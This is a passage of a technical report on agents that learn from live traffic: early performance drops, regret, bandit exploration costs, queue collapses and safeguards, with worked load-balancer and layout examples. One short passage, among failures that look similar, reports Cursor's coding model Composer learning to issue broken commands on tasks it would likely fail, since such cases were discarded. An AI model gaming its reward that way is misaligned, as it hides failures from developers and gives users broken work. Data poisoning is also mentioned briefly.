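# Why agents that learn from live traffic need safety constraints: the early drop in performance

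## What it means to learn from live traffic, and how an early drop is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves its decisions by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward.

Most agents learn before anyone depends on them. Some learn while they serve real users or run a real system, and these often perform worse than the system they replaced before they outperform it. That period of worse performance is the early drop, and it is the main reason engineers put limits on this kind of learning.

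### One example: a load balancer

A large website keeps copies of its data on many servers, and a load balancer decides which server gets each request. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) treats load balancing as a reinforcement-learning problem.

The agent observes how many requests are waiting at each server and which servers already hold a copy of the current request. Each action selects a server and a timeout. If no reply arrives before the timeout, the balancer sends a second copy to another server, and the user gets whichever reply arrives first. Short timeouts help requests that are stuck behind slow ones, but every copy adds work, and frequent copying overloads the servers when the site is busy.

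The reward is the negative of the time since the last decision multiplied by the number of unfinished requests. If 12 requests stay open for 5 milliseconds, the reward is −60. Each request adds to the penalty for as long as it stays open, so an agent that maximises its total reward also minimises the total time that users wait.

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. Here the policy is a neural network that gives a probability to each pair of server and timeout, and training adjusts the network so that actions with better results become more likely. This is hard because actions have consequences beyond their own reward. For example, a needless copy sent now lengthens a queue that later requests must join.

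Three more terms describe how such an agent fares in service:

- The baseline policy is the one already in service, and the learner's losses are measured against it. For a load balancer it might be a one-line rule: send each request to the shortest queue.
- Exploration means taking actions whose value is uncertain in order to learn it, such as trying a 3-millisecond timeout to see what happens.
- Regret is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action.

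Regret and loss against the baseline are easy to confuse. Suppose the best possible policy would earn 100 points a day, the baseline earns 80 and the learner earns 85. The learner's regret is 15 points a day, yet the operator gains 5 points a day by switching to it. Operators mostly care about the comparison with the baseline, because they were earning 80 points before, not 100.

### Simulators, records and the real system

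An agent can learn from a simulator, from recorded data or from live traffic, meaning the real requests, users or jobs that a system serves. A simulator is a software model of the system, where mistakes do no real harm and time can run faster than real time. Recorded data consists of logs of what an earlier policy did. The logs are real, but they hold results only for the actions that policy took. If the old load balancer never used a 3-millisecond timeout, for example, the logs contain no results for one. In online learning, the agent learns from the results of its own actions on live traffic while it runs the real system, so its mistakes affect real requests, users or jobs.

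Despite those drawbacks, the first reason to learn online is that simulators differ from real systems. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for traffic-light control, lists four things that can differ between a simulator and the street: what the agent observes, how its actions are carried out, how the system responds and what the reward measures. Some of these differences are subtle. For example, *Emulation vs Simulation* (2026), a study of programs that control sending rates over satellite links, points out that a simulator's clock stops while the model computes its next action. The delay between observing and acting therefore doesn't affect a large, slow model until it runs on a real network.

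Some of the clearest measurements come from internet video. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *OnRL*, took two video-call controllers that had learned in a simulator and tested them in the simulator and on a laboratory testbed, using the same three-hour network recording. The rate at which the picture froze was 65% higher on the testbed for one controller and 51% higher for the other. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in situ*, streamed video to 63,508 people and randomly assigned each session to one of several control schemes. Sophisticated and machine-learned schemes that had done well in emulation had trouble beating a simple rule based on how much video the viewer's player had stored. The researchers' own controller, Fugu, did far worse with real viewers when trained in an emulator than when trained on data from the deployment.

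The gap varies in size. In one of the satellite scenarios, a learned controller called Orca was about as efficient after retraining in simulation as in emulation with real network software. Orca adjusts the decisions of an older hand-written rule, which probably limits the mistakes it can make.

People are harder to simulate than networks. Developers now often test assistants against a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that plays the part of the user. To check this practice, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulated users, all dealing with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations, because the simulated customers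 were polite, gave all the details at once and seldom pushed back. The human participants were also playing a role, so real customers may behave differently from them. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that success rates also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

These errors carry over into training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained against a role-playing model to the untrained original 51% of the time, no better than chance. The rate was 58% for the assistant trained against a simulator fitted to real conversations.

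That last result confirms that poor simulators waste training, but the researchers fixed the problem with a better simulator built from records. Fugu's remedy was recorded data from the deployment. Neither remedy required an agent to explore on real users. The faults of simulators are therefore a reason to use real data, but online learning needs a separate reason.

The stronger reason to learn from live traffic is that workloads change. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, show request rates from a large web company's production cluster that drift smoothly, jump, or follow no visible pattern. In their simulated system, a pretrained agent did badly on a workload far from those in its training. Mao and colleagues argue that no amount of advance training can cover every future workload, and that an agent trained on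 a broad mixture will perform worse than one fitted to the current workload.

Results from a live service fit this account. Zhang and colleagues ran their online learner, with a conventional rule as a fallback, for a month in Alibaba's Taobao Live app with 151 users. The overall freeze rate fell from 2.04% under the app's usual rule to 1.75%. It fell from 8.23% to 2.27% on unsteady connections but rose from 0.14% to 1.13% on stable ones. When a connection changes little, continued exploration may do more harm than good.

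Operators must also meet service-level agreements, which are contracts that promise a standard of service, such as a maximum delay. Failing to meet that standard is a violation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learning in mobile networks, lists these agreements among the reasons researchers usually train in simulation. The agreements allow little free exploration on a production network.

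### Three measures of an early drop

Measuring an early drop requires plotting the learner's performance from the moment online learning begins, alongside the baseline policy's performance under the same conditions. Three numbers then describe the drop.

- **Depth** is the largest gap between the baseline and the learner while the learner is below.
- **Duration** is the time until the learner climbs back to the baseline's level and stays there.
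- **Cumulative loss** is the area between the two curves over that time, or, with daily figures, the sum of the daily shortfalls.

One number isn't enough to measure an early drop, as a hypothetical example shows. A baseline load balancer answers 90% of requests on time. Two learners each take over the same amount of traffic, and both reach 95% by the tenth day.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
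|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (%) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Learner A (%) | 40 | 85 | 90 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Learner B (%) | 80 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 |

Learners A and B end with the same score, so the final score alone doesn't show how much their early drops differ. A's drop is 50 points deep and lasts two days, while B's is 20 points deep and lasts eight. The daily shortfalls add up to 55 points for A and 113 for B. At a million requests a day, A therefore delivers 550,000 more late answers than the baseline would have, and B delivers 1,130,000 more.

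Which learner is worse depends on what the operator has promised. If the operator promised at least 60% on time every day, A breaks that promise on the first day and B never does. If the promise was an average of at least 85% over the ten days, A meets it with 87.8% and B misses it with 79.2%.

We can also calculate from these figures when each learner's gains offset its early losses. If both learners stay at 95%, A reaches that point during day 15 and B during day 32. If the workload changes in the third week, B will have lost more than it gained, however good its final policy was.

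Early drops are harder to measure in practice than in the invented case, partly because there is more than one possible reference level. An agent with some prior training may start above the baseline, at 93%, and dip to 91%, which is below its starting level but not below the baseline. A report should state which of the two it uses.

The time window also matters, since a long average can hide a short, deep drop. On their testbed, Zhang and colleagues compared a video controller that started learning from scratch with one that combined the experience of eight earlier models. Over an hour, the second controller's average picture quality was 41% higher. That average doesn't show that the first controller's worst pictures, which were of extremely low quality, came at the beginning.

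A fair comparison also depends on how the baseline curve is measured. Yan and colleagues assigned sessions at random, so every scheme faced the same mix of networks over the same period. In the Taobao Live trial, each session ran the usual rule for its first ten minutes and the learner afterwards, so the comparison is only roughly fair.

Sometimes performance never recovers. Hamadanian and colleagues simulated a system much like the load balancer, using production records as input, and found that without safeguards the delay of the slowest requests could grow without limit. The drop's duration and cumulative loss then have no finite value. A drop is called a collapse when it is so deep that the agent or the system does not recover without intervention.

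### Failures that look similar

Four failures other than an early drop can lower an agent's performance after it goes live, and they need different fixes.

*Drift* is a change in the environment that makes a once-good policy unsuitable, as when Mao and colleagues suddenly doubled the rate of requests in their simulated load balancer. *Forgetting* is the loss of an old skill through training on new conditions. In the simulations of Hamadanian and colleagues, the agent had to relearn a workload that returned after an absence. *Poisoning* is the deliberate corruption of the data an agent learns from, for example by a competitor who sends an advertising system thousands of fake clicks. A *faulty reward* rewards the agent for something its designers did not want. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an example at the company Cursor, which trains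 its coding model Composer on users' reactions. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded such cases instead of penalising them.

Running a baseline at the same time helps to tell these failures apart. A load spike usually hurts both the baseline and the learner, while exploration hurts only the learner. A faulty reward is harder to spot, because the recorded reward may rise while users are worse off. The failures also overlap, since an agent has to explore again after drift, which causes another early drop.

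### Two meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word "safe" for two different promises about online learning.

A *performance constraint* requires the learner's accumulated reward to stay close to what the baseline would have earned, for example at least 95% of it. The learner can perform poorly at times as long as its total stays above that limit. Mao and colleagues mention a version for video streaming, in which a company keeps running a fixed rule alongside the learner and treats the situation as unsafe when the learner performs much worse than the rule.

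A *state constraint* forbids certain conditions of the system, no matter how much total reward the agent could earn by entering them. Mao and colleagues define it by marking some states as bad and changing the decision problem so that an agent that enters a bad state can never leave it and receives a reward of minus infinity there.

Neither guarantee implies the other. A load balancer can match the baseline's average waiting time over a week even if one server's queue overflows during that week. It can also keep every queue short but remain permanently slower than the baseline.

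In practice the state constraint is usually less strict than its definition. Mao and colleagues had a simple trusted rule take over when any server reached 100 waiting requests. In their simulation the longest queue passed 100 after each change of workload, but it stayed below 300, and response times stayed under the target of 100 milliseconds. The threshold was set below the level at which queues become dangerous, so its usefulness depends on how fast the system can get worse after crossing it.

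## Why exploration costs most at the start

The argument for limiting online learning has five premises:

1. The learner does not know the value of some of its possible actions.
2. It learns an action's value only by taking that action.
3. Some of those actions are worse than the baseline policy.
4. On live traffic, users bear the loss when the learner takes a worse action.
5. Maximising long-run reward sets no limit on losses in any given period.

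An operator who can't afford large short-term losses must add a limit, because the learner's objective doesn't include one. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager wants an algorithm to choose its website's content. Zonlex needs cash to operate and can't lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The manager knows that standard algorithms experiment "wildly" at first, but an algorithm that never explores can't find anything better than the current website.

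### The cost of trying five options

A bandit problem is the simplest setting in which a learner has to explore. The learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options, each with an unknown average reward, and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Its choices don't affect the rewards available in later rounds, so any early loss comes from exploration alone.

Suppose a website can show any of five page layouts. The current layout, the baseline, earns an average of 0.5 per visit. One alternative earns 0.6 and the other three earn 0.4 each. The learner doesn't know these averages, and each visit returns the layout's average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Trying each layout once therefore reveals very little, because the 0.6 layout beats the baseline only 53% of the time.

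The simplest plan is to try every layout equally often and then keep the best. During these trials, the learner earns 0.46 per visit on average, 0.04 less than the baseline. The noisier the results, the longer the trials must last. With n visits per layout, the difference between two observed averages has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of √(2/n). At 800 visits per layout, the standard error is 0.05, half the true gap between the best layout and the baseline, so the learner ranks those two correctly about 98% of the time.

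Trying five layouts for 800 visits each takes 4,000 visits. Each visit scores 0.04 points below the baseline, for a total loss of 160 points. The better layout then scores 0.1 points more per visit than the baseline, so it makes up the loss after another 1,600 visits.

These figures depend heavily on the size of the improvement. If the best layout earned 0.55 instead of 0.6, the learner would need four times as many visits to detect the difference with the same confidence. The trials would take 16,000 visits and lose 800 points, and recovering those points would take another 16,000 visits. If the best layout earns 0.6 and the operator already knows from good records that the baseline earns 0.5, the learner can skip the baseline and needs only 400 visits for each of the other four layouts, which reduces the loss to 80 points.

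### The upper-confidence-bound rule

Giving each layout the same number of trials is wasteful, because the learner keeps showing poor layouts long after their results have begun to look bad. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adjusts its choices as results come in. It scores each option by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the option's average reward so far, then picks the option with the highest score. In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the learner has tried that option, and ln is the natural logarithm.

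The learner can choose an option because its results are good or because it has few results. The bonus for having few results shrinks each time the learner tries the option and grows slowly while the learner leaves it alone, so the learner never rules out an option permanently.

At first, the bonus affects UCB's choices more than the observed averages do. At round 100, an option with 20 trials has a bonus of 0.68, more than three times the gap between the best and worst layouts. At this stage UCB spreads its choices almost evenly, whatever the true averages are. The table shows estimates of how UCB would divide visits among the five layouts. These estimates treat every observed average as exact, so a real run would differ because of chance.

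| Visits so far | Visits to the 0.6 layout | Visits to the baseline | Visits to each 0.4 layout | Points gained or lost against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 22 | 16 | −1.8 |
| 1,000 | 497 | 194 | 103 | +19 |
| 4,000 | 2,819 | 531 | 217 | +217 |

The learner shows the three poor layouts on nearly half of the first 100 visits, but on only about 11% of visits between 1,000 and 4,000. By visit 4,000 it is 217 points ahead of the baseline, whereas showing every layout equally often would have left it 160 points behind. An adaptive rule can therefore avoid most of the loss from exploration, and in this example the early drop is slight.

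The shortfall would be much larger with more bad options to rule out. If the number of layouts that earn 0.4 rises from three to twenty, the same calculation puts UCB 74 points behind the baseline after 1,000 visits. That is about 15% of what the baseline would have earned, and more than Zonlex could tolerate.

### How long the early phase lasts

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) proved in *Explore First, Exploit Next* that no reasonable rule, even one cleverer than UCB, can skip the early phase. They describe three phases. At first the learner draws all the options about equally often and regret grows almost linearly, so each round adds about as much regret as the one before. A transition follows as the learner gathers enough results to tell the options apart. Only the last phase has the slow growth that bandit algorithms are known for, with regret rising as the logarithm of time. They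 warn that applications with many options may never reach that phase.

"Reasonable" has a precise meaning in each of their theorems. The simplest condition is that, in every possible problem, the learner chooses the best option at least as often on average as random choice would. Such a learner gives even a poor option at least half of an equal share of the trials for the first 1/(8D) rounds, where D measures how easily data can distinguish that option from one that beats the current best. This measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for the noise in the layout example it is half the square of the gap. Halving the gap therefore makes the guaranteed phase four times as long.

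Another theorem covers all the inferior options together, and the early phase it describes lengthens in proportion to the number of options. Its conditions are also mild. The learner must not favour one of two equally good best options, and it must not choose the best option less often when the others get worse. According to the paper, UCB and every other well-performing strategy its authors could think of meet these conditions.

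For the five layouts, this second theorem covers only the first 31 visits, during which the learner must show layouts other than the best at least 40% of the time. Equal trials take 4,000 visits, so the theorem proves there are early losses without showing that they must last long. The guaranteed phase is longer when options are hard to tell apart. With two options that succeed 50% and 49% of the time, the first theorem covers 625 rounds. In the paper's simulations, the linear phase probably lasted longer than the theorem guarantees.

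The result also concerns regret, not loss against the baseline. A rule that always shows the baseline layout has linearly growing regret but no early drop. Linear regret causes an early drop only if the options the learner tries are worse on average than the baseline. If the current layout were one of those that earn 0.4, trying all the layouts equally, for an average of 0.46, would be a gain from the first visit. Premise 3 should therefore be replaced with the stronger claim that the typical exploratory action is worse than the baseline. This is likely where engineers have spent years improving the baseline, as they have at Zonlex.

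The conditions also exclude learners that deliberately favour the baseline, so the theorems don't rule out protecting baseline performance in this way. Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, uses only the baseline at first and doesn't explore until it has accumulated enough reward to offset a possible loss. Early on, it therefore chooses the best option less often than random selection would, unless the baseline is the best option.

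### What neural networks add

A deep reinforcement-learning agent, whose policy is a neural network, usually has a harder start than a bandit learner with five options, which only has to estimate five averages.

Training from scratch begins with random weights, so the network's first decisions have nothing to do with the task. An untrained load balancer that chooses among 10 servers and 4 timeouts picks from 40 combinations without using queue lengths sensibly. Sending each request to the shortest queue is likely to work much better. The video controller that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch also produced its worst pictures at the start.

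Designers also add randomness to an agent's choices. Some agents take a random action a fixed share of the time, and others receive a small extra reward for varying their choices. Without this, a network can settle on the first action that happens to work. The harm depends on the volume of traffic. A load balancer that handles 1,000 requests a second and randomises 10% of its decisions makes 100 random decisions every second. Designers often reduce the randomness as training proceeds, so most of the harm again comes at the start.

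Many agents also estimate the value of each action, and these estimates are poor when the agent has little data. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to pick one it has overestimated. If 40 actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.2 too high on average. Online learning corrects such errors, but only after the agent has taken the action and a user has received the disappointing result.

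Corrections also take longer than in a bandit problem. The network needs reasonable estimates for every combination of queues that occurs, and because all the estimates depend on the same weights, an update that improves one can make another worse. Shared weights can also help, since an update for one combination may improve the estimates for similar ones.

Finally, an action can worsen the situations that follow it, so early mistakes can compound. The theorems of Garivier and colleagues assume that each option's average reward stays the same whatever the learner does, so they support the claim about deep reinforcement learning only by analogy.

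### When the learner can see what other actions would have earned

Premise 2 doesn't hold in every setting. A program that forecasts electricity demand can check all its candidate methods against the same day's demand, including the methods it didn't use. Researchers call this full information. If the learner had full information about the five layouts, it could show every visitor the baseline and still record what the other four would have earned. After 800 visits, it would have as much evidence as equal trials collect in 4,000, without losing anything relative to the baseline.

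Wu and colleagues sum up theoretical work on rewards that follow no fixed pattern by saying that a learner can protect a default action with essentially no increase in its regret against the best one. For example, Even-Dar, Mansour and colleagues (2008) designed an algorithm that can protect any one option, or any fixed mixture of options, chosen in advance. Its loss against that choice stays below a constant however long it runs, and its regret against the best option still grows only roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

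Limiting early losses is much harder when the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) worked out, up to constant factors, which combinations of worst-case regret a bandit algorithm can achieve against its various options. Wu and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a bandit learner can't get this protection with little added regret, because it has to explore actively to improve its estimates.

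The comparison shows that the early drop in performance comes from partial feedback, because both settings have the same uncertainty about the actions and the same number of bad ones. Most systems that serve live traffic get partial feedback. When a load balancer sends a request to one server, it can't measure how long another would have taken unless it also sends a copy there, which adds to the load. When an assistant gives one answer, it gets no data on how the user would have reacted to a different one.

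### When varied users replace exploration

Even with partial feedback, a learner may not need to explore on purpose. An option that is worse for most users may still look best for others. A greedy learner, which always picks the option with the highest estimated reward for the current user, would then try many options just by serving different people.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that this can be enough. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a list of numbers describing each user before it chooses. Their main guarantee depends on four conditions, along with some standard technical ones:

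- The learner has exactly two options.
- Users arrive independently of one another, from a population that doesn't change.
- Each option's expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the user, or a standard transformation of such a sum, as in logistic regression.
- The users are varied enough. If any flat boundary through the origin divides the possible descriptions in two, the users on each side must still vary in every direction. The authors call this covariate diversity.

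Under these conditions, the greedy learner's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the best rate any algorithm can achieve. The proof relies on each option looking better for at least a fixed share of users, however wrong the current estimates are. The learner therefore keeps receiving varied data about both options.

The diversity condition fails in some ordinary cases, such as when the rewards include an intercept, a part that is the same for every user. The five layouts are an extreme example because the visitors are all alike, so the reward is only an intercept. A greedy learner that has bad luck with the 0.6 layout early on can drop it and never try it again.

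Bastani and colleagues show that greedy learning still sometimes succeeds when the diversity condition fails or when there are more than two options. It is more likely to succeed with little noise, few options and more initial samples. When it fails, the learner settles on the wrong policy and its regret grows linearly.

An operator may not know in advance which case applies. The Greedy-First algorithm therefore begins greedily and, after an initial period, tests whether every option is still receiving varied data. If one isn't, it switches to a method that explores. In simulations of four set-ups, with 1,000 problems each, Greedy-First never switched in the two with enough diversity. In the two with an intercept, it switched 69 and 139 times and had lower regret than both the purely greedy learner and the methods that always explore. *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit* (Hao,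 Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) describes another algorithm that detects when users are suitably varied and then acts mostly greedily.

Tests on real data give the objection considerable support. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy learner beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. However, the datasets were recorded, so the populations in them couldn't react to the learner.

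Low total regret can hide repeated mistakes with a small group of patients. In one of the health datasets that Bastani and colleagues examined, the learner had to choose a low, medium or high dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The greedy learner had the lowest regret, although it never gave any patient the high dose. Very few patients needed that dose, so mistakes with them added little to the total. Bastani and colleagues note that greedy learning would do badly if the reward counted those mistakes more heavily.

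Greedy learning doesn't avoid the early drop in performance either. The warfarin data describe each patient with 93 numbers, so the regression method that Bastani and colleagues use needs at least 93 patients on a dose before it can properly estimate how well that dose works. They acknowledge that a greedy learner's choices are essentially random until it has enough data. The objection therefore weakens the case for deliberate exploration over the long run more than the case for limits at the beginning.

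### What a long-run objective permits

A learner that maximises long-run reward has good reason to explore early, because it can then use what it finds for longer. Suppose the website expects 100,000 visits. If the learner runs its 4,000 trials first, the trials lose 160 points, but the better layout earns an extra 9,600 over the remaining visits. Waiting 50,000 visits before starting would lose 5,000 of those extra points. *The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a more general result for a learner that must use some of its actions to discover what kinds of task exist. For a fixed number of such actions, expected regret is lowest if the learner takes them all at the start.

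The same objective permits very large losses. Over a million future visits, an improvement of 0.1 per visit would justify losing almost 100,000 points to find it, which is as much as the baseline earns in 200,000 visits. Many agents discount later rewards, or give them less weight, which makes large early losses less attractive but doesn't rule them out. A penalty for bad results has a similar effect, because the agent will accept the penalty whenever it expects a larger gain. The penalty is a true limit only if it is infinite, like the one Mao and colleagues attach to bad states.

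A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The visitors who see the poor layouts during the trials may not be the ones who later get the better one. Some losses aren't counted in the reward. Bastani and colleagues point out that an inappropriate advertisement can make a company lose a customer permanently, and that it may be unethical for a doctor to choose a treatment that doesn't look best for the patient.

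The operator also has a practical reason to want a limit. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, observe that online algorithms guarantee nothing about the policies they use while learning, especially at the very beginning. A manager who sees heavy losses may shut down the learner before it has had time to improve. The company would then have borne the losses from exploration without getting any of the benefit.

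Limiting exploration also delays improvement. Suppose the website sends only 10% of its visitors to the trials and shows everyone else the baseline. The average loss falls from 0.04 to 0.004 per visit, which is less than 1% of what the baseline earns. The trials still lose 160 points in total, but they now last 40,000 visits instead of 4,000. During the extra 36,000 visits, the operator misses 3,600 points that the better layout could have earned. If the best layout earned only 0.55, the trials would last 160,000 visits. Wu and colleagues point out that when the best options are close together, the common practice of testing on a small share of traffic may take too long to find the winner, and stopping early wastes the possible improvement.

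## How a bad start can become a lasting failure

When a website shows someone a poor layout, the loss ends with that visit. A load balancer's mistakes can last longer, because needless copies lengthen the queues it has to handle next. The condition of a system at a given moment is called its state, and an agent has to work from the state that its earlier actions produced.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. The "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) shows why they need an assumption like this. An agent faces two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No algorithm can do better than guess, because the agent can't tell which is which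 without trying one, and by then it can't go back.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that good performance later can make up for any mistake. Another approach compares the agent only with the best it could still do after its earlier mistakes. By that measure, an agent that has overloaded its servers can score perfectly from then on if it handles the overload well.

Plaut and colleagues instead have the agent maximise the product of its payoffs, where each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. A payoff of zero in any round makes the product zero, whatever happens afterwards. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, the agent can ask less and less often.

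Mistakes with queues are usually less final than this. Some queues clear without help, while others keep growing until an operator intervenes.

### A queue that stops clearing

If servers can handle 100 requests a second and 90 arrive, a learner that starts duplicating 20% of them while exploring raises the load to 108 a second. The queue then grows by 8 requests a second, and after ten minutes 4,800 requests, including copies, are waiting. If the learner then stops duplicating, the servers have spare capacity for 10 requests a second, so they need another eight minutes to clear the queue.

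A request that arrives at the end of the ten minutes waits 48 seconds. Of the 97,200 requests that arrive before the queue clears, 43,200 arrive in the eight minutes after the learner has corrected its mistake. Their delays come from the queue that built up earlier, so they are not a fair measure of the corrected policy.

The same mistake does much more harm when the servers are busier:

| Requests a second | Load with 20% duplicated | Waiting after ten minutes | Time to clear |
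|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 96 | 0 | none |
| 90 | 108 | 4,800 | 8 minutes |
| 95 | 114 | 8,400 | 28 minutes |
| 98 | 117.6 | 10,560 | 88 minutes |

An operator who tried out the learner at a quiet hour might therefore see no lasting queue at all.

In each of these cases the queue clears because the load falls once the learner stops. Now suppose the balancer copies every request that has waited too long. With 4,800 requests waiting, every new request waits too long and gets a copy. The load becomes 180 requests a second and the queue grows by 80 a second, even though the original mistake has ended. The queue won't clear until someone turns duplication off or fewer than 50 new requests arrive each second.

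Whether the system recovers depends on how long the mistake lasts. If the balancer copies requests after 5 seconds, the danger point is a queue of 500, which the learner's mistake produces in about a minute. A 30-second mistake leaves 240 requests waiting, which clear in 24 seconds, but a two-minute mistake causes a collapse. This arithmetic assumes that a copy takes as much work as the original and that the servers never cancel one, so a real system might tolerate a longer mistake.

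### Training with and without a safeguard

Hamadanian and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in a simulated proxy that passes requests on to ten servers. The proxy always chooses the shortest queue, and the agent decides only when to send a duplicate request (hedging). Every half second, the agent either picks one of six timeouts, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or turns duplicates off. Its choice applies to all requests that arrive in that half second, and each request gets at most one duplicate.

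Duplicates are useful here because one request in ten, chosen at random, takes ten times as long as it should. The reward is the negative of the tail latency, the delay that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed. The agent sees the queue lengths, recent processing times and arrival rates.

The arrival rates and request sizes came from the web company's production logs for one day in February 2018. The simulator generated everything else, including the random slowdowns.

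The researchers trained agents online with and without a safeguard adapted from the one Mao and colleagues used. The safeguard turns off duplication when any queue passes 50 requests and returns control to the agent when every queue is below 3. Because of the wide gap between the thresholds, the agent resumes learning with nearly empty queues.

Without the safeguard, tail latency could reach ten times its worst level with the safeguard. In some runs without it, the agent never learned, and queues grew past tens of thousands of requests. Once the queues were long enough, every request took more than 300 milliseconds, the longest timeout, so the agent sent a duplicate of every request whichever timeout it chose. The queues could drain only if the agent chose to send no duplicates.

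An untrained agent is unlikely to turn duplication off often enough. If it picks at random among its seven options, it does so only one-seventh of the time. In the example with 90 requests a second, an overloaded queue would still grow by about 67 requests a second on average.

The chart comparing the two kinds of training covers one workload and three random starting points. The researchers say the failures to learn happened "occasionally" but give no rate. Their result shows that exploration can cause a collapse in a plausible model of a web service, but not how often this would happen.

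### Learning from a broken system

A collapse also deprives the agent of the data it needs to recover. The training method in these experiments discards each batch of data after one update, so an agent whose queues have grown to 10,000 soon trains only on data from very long queues. In that data, a long delay follows every action, and the right action makes the next delay only slightly shorter.

The queue also keeps reaching lengths that the agent has never seen. Neural networks handle inputs far outside their training data poorly, so an unfamiliar state leads to a poor action, which leads to a still less familiar state. Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano call this the extrapolation loop in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (2024). Simulators break the loop by resetting the system from time to time, but on live traffic a reset could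 mean dropping users' requests.

*Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2024) examines which actions push agents into this loop. A state space is unbounded when a quantity such as queue length has no upper limit. In the paper's simplest simulation, one server chooses at each step which of two queues to serve. The agent starts with a random policy, and the simulation is never reset. The destabilising action is to serve an empty queue while jobs wait in the other one.

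The agent, trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update, served an empty queue in about 40% of its actions. This mistake is hard for the agent to detect because jobs arrive and finish at random. A good action appears to have done nothing when a new job arrives just as the server finishes one, and serving an empty queue appears harmless when no job arrives.

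The researchers' remedy has two parts. The first adds the change in the sum of the squared queue lengths to the agent's cost. Suppose one queue holds 100 jobs and the other is empty. If the server picks the empty queue and a job joins the long one, the ordinary cost is the new total, 101. If the server instead finishes a job from the long queue and none arrives, the cost is 99. These costs differ by only 2% because both mostly count jobs that were already waiting. With the added term, they become 302 and −100.

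The extra term doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the best policies keep queues under control. Each step adds the new squared queue length and subtracts the old one, so nearly all of these terms cancel over a long run, and their average tends to zero under those policies.

The second part of the remedy compresses the queue lengths before they enter the network. On a logarithmic scale, a queue of 10 becomes about 2.4 and a queue of 10,000 about 9.2, so the input for an extreme queue is closer to those the agent has already encountered.

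In the two-queue simulation, the extra cost term alone quickly stopped the agent from serving empty queues. After 100,000 steps, it had no more than 20 jobs waiting 95% of the time, while the plain agent never did. A harder version with faulty connections needed both the extra cost and compression. Compression alone didn't stabilise the system, and the extra cost alone did significantly worse than the combination.

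In four of six queueing simulations, the combined method beat or closely matched a strong traditional rule, even though the rule had information about the system that the agent lacked. All the algorithms were unstable in one of the most heavily loaded simulations. Better training signals therefore reduce the danger, but the system still needs spare capacity.

*QGym (2024)*, a set of simulated queueing networks for comparing such methods, gives similar results. Unmodified PPO failed to stabilise the network in every setting. It did much better when first trained to imitate a stable policy, but still did worse than traditional rules. It outperformed them in most cases only with a built-in work-conserving policy, under which a server never sits idle while there is work it could do.

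Designers can therefore prevent some collapses by removing actions that are never useful. This is harder with duplication, because a 3-millisecond timeout can be helpful when the servers are quiet and ruinous when they are busy. Any restriction on it has to depend on how busy the servers are.

Wigmore and colleagues use a restriction of this kind. The agent acts only within a limited set of states, and a policy known to keep queues stable takes over everywhere else. They prove that the system stays stable whatever the agent does within those states. Stable here means that the long-run average queue length is finite, which is a weak guarantee, because a finite average can still be very large.

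The size of the region is a trade-off. *RL-QN (2020)* had already combined a learner below a queue threshold with a simple rule above it, and proved that a high enough threshold could bring the average backlog as close to the best possible as desired. But a high threshold also lets longer queues build up while the agent is still learning.

### Video streaming recovers more easily

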